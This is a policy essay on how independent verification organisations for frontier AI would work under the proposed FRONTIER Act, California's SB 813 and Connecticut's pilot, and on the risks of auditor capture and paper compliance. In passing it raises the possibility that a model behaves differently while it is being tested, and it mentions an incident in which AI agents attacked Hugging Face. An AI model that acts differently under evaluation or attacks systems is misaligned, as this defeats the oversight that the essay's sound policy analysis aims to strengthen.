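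In Hadfield and Clark's model, government sets the outcome and licensed private regulators compete to find ways to achieve it. The outcome can be a number, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Companies must hire a licensed regulator. A bank's regulator might build software that samples the bank's transactions automatically, a tool Hadfield and Clark doubt a government agency would develop. Government audits the private regulators against the outcome it set. One regulator can hold licences from several countries with different requirements.

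Hadfield and Clark do not expect the model to work everywhere, and catastrophic risk is a difficult case for it. A government can compare two regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes. Suppose instead that one AI verifier is careful, so its clients together have a 0.1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and another is careless, so its clients have a 1% chance. The probability that neither group causes a catastrophe in ten years is

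0.999¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%.

The government would then probably see perfect records from both verifiers. Developers would see that the careless verifier was cheaper and less trouble, so competition would favour it. Officials could avoid this only by judging the verifiers' methods, since they could not judge the results.

### The FRONTIER Act step by step

The FRONTIER Act follows Hadfield and Clark's model in part. The procedure in the bill as introduced is as follows:

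1. An organisation that wants to become an IVO sends a plan to an Under Secretary of Commerce. It proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, a procedure for corrective action, and a way to keep up with changes in the technology.
2. The Under Secretary may license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Expert panels can advise on particular risks.
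3. Each very large developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO must assess the developer's internal use of its models as well as the models it releases.
4. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, listing any deficiencies and the corrective action it recommends.
5. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is adequate, and the developer must pass the opinion on to the Under Secretary.
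6. If new information makes an earlier finding invalid, the IVO has seven days to report it. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.
7. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO that loses its independence, strays materially from its plan, relies on obsolete methods, or verifies models that fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. In the last case, the IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had recommended an adequate remedy and the developer did not carry it out.

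At the fifth step, a developer must answer the IVO's recommendations and faces penalties of up to $1 million a day if it doesn't, but the bill does not expressly penalise a developer that answers by refusing to follow them. It leaves the Under Secretary to decide by regulation when corrective action is mandatory. Without such a regulation, the government might know for months that a developer's safeguards were inadequate and be unable to act until the risk became imminent.

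The bill also protects IVOs from most lawsuits. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The protection may be necessary, because few organisations would risk bankruptcy over a client's model. But an IVO that underestimated a risk would at worst lose its licence, unlike the insurers in Weil's proposal.

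### Whose outcome is it?

Under this bill, Congress would define much of the desired outcome. It would name the value, define a catastrophe, and require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would supply the measures and the evidence, and estimate the benefits and the risk. Since informed people's estimates of the risk can differ a hundredfold, the IVO would in practice decide how much risk to accept.

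But the Under Secretary would first have to approve the IVO's methods, and judging them adequate requires some view of what adequate means. The government would therefore still have to answer part of the question that the bill leaves to the IVO.

That could still be an improvement. Officials may find it easier to compare five competing plans than to write one, just as an examiner can recognise a good answer without being able to produce it. If five developers were large enough to need an IVO, the Under Secretary would also receive at least ten assessments a year, and each licence would help show what "acceptable" meant. American nuclear regulators worked out what "adequate protection" meant in a similar way, though they knew much more about what they were licensing.

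### California's auditors and Connecticut's pilot

Two states have already passed laws on verification. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for designating IVOs, and AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors more generally. (Some earlier articles report that SB 813 had failed.)

Under SB 813, an auditor that wants the state's designation must demonstrate its expertise and propose its own benchmarks and methods, but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An early version would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have given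 developers a strong reason to find a lenient certifier.

AB 1405 sets rules for the auditors themselves. From January 1, 2029, auditors must register with the state before selling audits of companies' compliance with California's AI laws, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). According to Mondaq, they must keep their reports for at least ten years, may not review their own earlier work, and may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client company in the previous 12 months. A week and a half after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to open the register in 2027 and to publish the criteria for IVOs by May 1 of that year.

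Connecticut leaves more of the outcome for the verifier to define. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state will run a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 with at most five IVOs. Each applicant lists the harms it wants to prevent. For each risk, it must propose a definition of the acceptable level, metrics to show whether that level produces "beneficial outcomes", and targets for those metrics. The state's consumer protection commissioner then decides whether to approve the applicant.

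| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | California's SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes, if they are very large | No | No |
| Who chooses the harms? | Congress | Not specified | The verifier, with state approval |
| Who sets the acceptable risk? | Congress writes a test, and the verifier applies it | Not specified | The verifier, with state approval |
| Who proposes the measures? | The verifier | The verifier | The verifier |
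| What can verification do in a private lawsuit? | Not specified for developers, but verifiers are immune from most claims | It is relevant but not conclusive | It can be evidence about the verified risk, unless the developer was reckless or ignored a required correction |

In Connecticut, one IVO might accept a 1% error rate in a medical chatbot and another only 0.1%, and the state could approve both. This has some value as an experiment, because the state could compare the two groups of chatbots' records after a few years. The state can remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the harm the IVO claimed to prevent and the harm exposes a material flaw in the IVO's methods. That lets officials test an IVO's methods against common harms, but a catastrophe would expose a flaw too late, and the pilot is unlikely to last long enough to include one.

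The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. Developers may also see little reason to join, because they cannot use verification to defend themselves against the state.

### Paper compliance

One objection to planning rules is that companies will write plans without making their operations safer. BP's 2009 plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico included walruses in the local wildlife, though none live there, and listed a turtle expert who had died in 2005 as a contact. Federal officials approved the plan. In 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in history.

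Defenders of planning rules can reply that such failures come from judging plans on paper. Meat inspectors take samples, and an IVO with access to a developer's systems could test them. It could hire people to try to steal a model's weights, or time how long the developer takes to shut a model down on request. A careful reader would also have caught the mention of walruses in BP's plan.

The reply is convincing for the parts of a plan that someone can test. It is weaker for a claim that a model will remain under control once it is more capable than its testers, since a model may behave differently during a test. An IVO could confirm that the developer ran every test in its framework and still not know what the results meant.

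### Verifiers and the companies that pay them

Developers would choose and pay their IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, and they may do so under SB 813 at market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. But even an IVO with a fixed fee has a reason to be agreeable if it wants to keep a client. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

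An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how serious this problem can be and how to reduce it. Factories there hired their own auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

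For about half of 473 factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

Californian officials may copy part of this. In November 2026, a panel of experts that Newsom had convened recommended licensing IVOs and considering whether the state should assign them to developers. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their own IVOs. However, the Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, as the researchers did with the pollution readings. Repeating a measurement exposes a dishonest auditor only if the measurement has a right answer. Two IVOs could honestly disagree about whether a developer's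 safeguards were adequate, so it would be hard to tell whether they differed honestly or one was favouring its client.

### A shortage of assessors

Few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them work for the companies that build them. Rules on independence make the shortage worse, because the best-qualified candidates may have recently left a developer or still own its shares.

The FRONTIER Act allows for this in an odd way. Very large developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. The duty would never begin if no organisation qualified, but if one small IVO did, the year would start for every developer, even though all but one might have nobody to hire. The bill would let IVOs subcontract specialised work. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress,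 to report every year on whether there were enough IVOs.

Hadfield and Clark would reply that a legal duty to buy verification creates the market for it. People have little reason to set up a verification firm or invent better tests if no developer has to pay for them. This is plausible over several years, since demand for financial audits helped create a large accounting profession. But accountants had centuries to develop their methods. More demand would attract more assessors, but they might still have nothing reliable to measure.

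### Private bodies and public values

A verifier that decides how much catastrophic risk is acceptable makes that choice for people who didn't hire it and can't vote it out. Hadfield and Clark set out to avoid this democratic deficit, and Connecticut's pilot comes close to recreating it.

Supporters can point out that a public official must approve each verifier's definition, and that unelected agencies such as the NRC make similar choices. The comparison is fair if the official has the staff and the confidence to reject a definition. Connecticut will run its pilot "within available appropriations", which doesn't guarantee either.

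California's plans have moved towards public standards. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that in September 2026 Newsom asked for advice on checking developers' frameworks against standards that an IVO considered adequate. Hadfield was on the panel that responded. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the panel recommended that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. From December 7, legislators can introduce bills based on these recommendations.

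The panel's approach would restore the division of work in Hadfield and Clark's model. It would also require California to write the standards that SB 813 let it avoid. The state could begin with measures it already knows how to describe, such as protecting model weights from theft, isolating test environments and being able to shut the model down.

### What experts expected

An early 2025 survey of experts casts doubt on mandatory verification. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's earlier answers.

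After three rounds, the experts considered most of the measures uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and they had become more sceptical about feasibility during the study. They found incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may carry out which activities came last. The experts thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

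The ranking is a reason for caution about verification, but it is weak evidence that voluntary standards would make people safer. Twenty-four experts gave their opinions, and nobody tested the measures. The study considered feasibility as well as desirability, so a measure could rank low partly because the experts doubted that any legislature would pass it.

Some of those doubts have held up better than others. The experts finished in February 2025, before California passed SB 53 and well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. As the experts expected, Congress has still not passed a comprehensive law. But Illinois has since enacted mandatory audits, and a Republican and a Democrat have proposed them nationwide. The experts' doubts about whether audits are desirable are harder to dismiss, and the first evidence from Illinois will not arrive until 2028.
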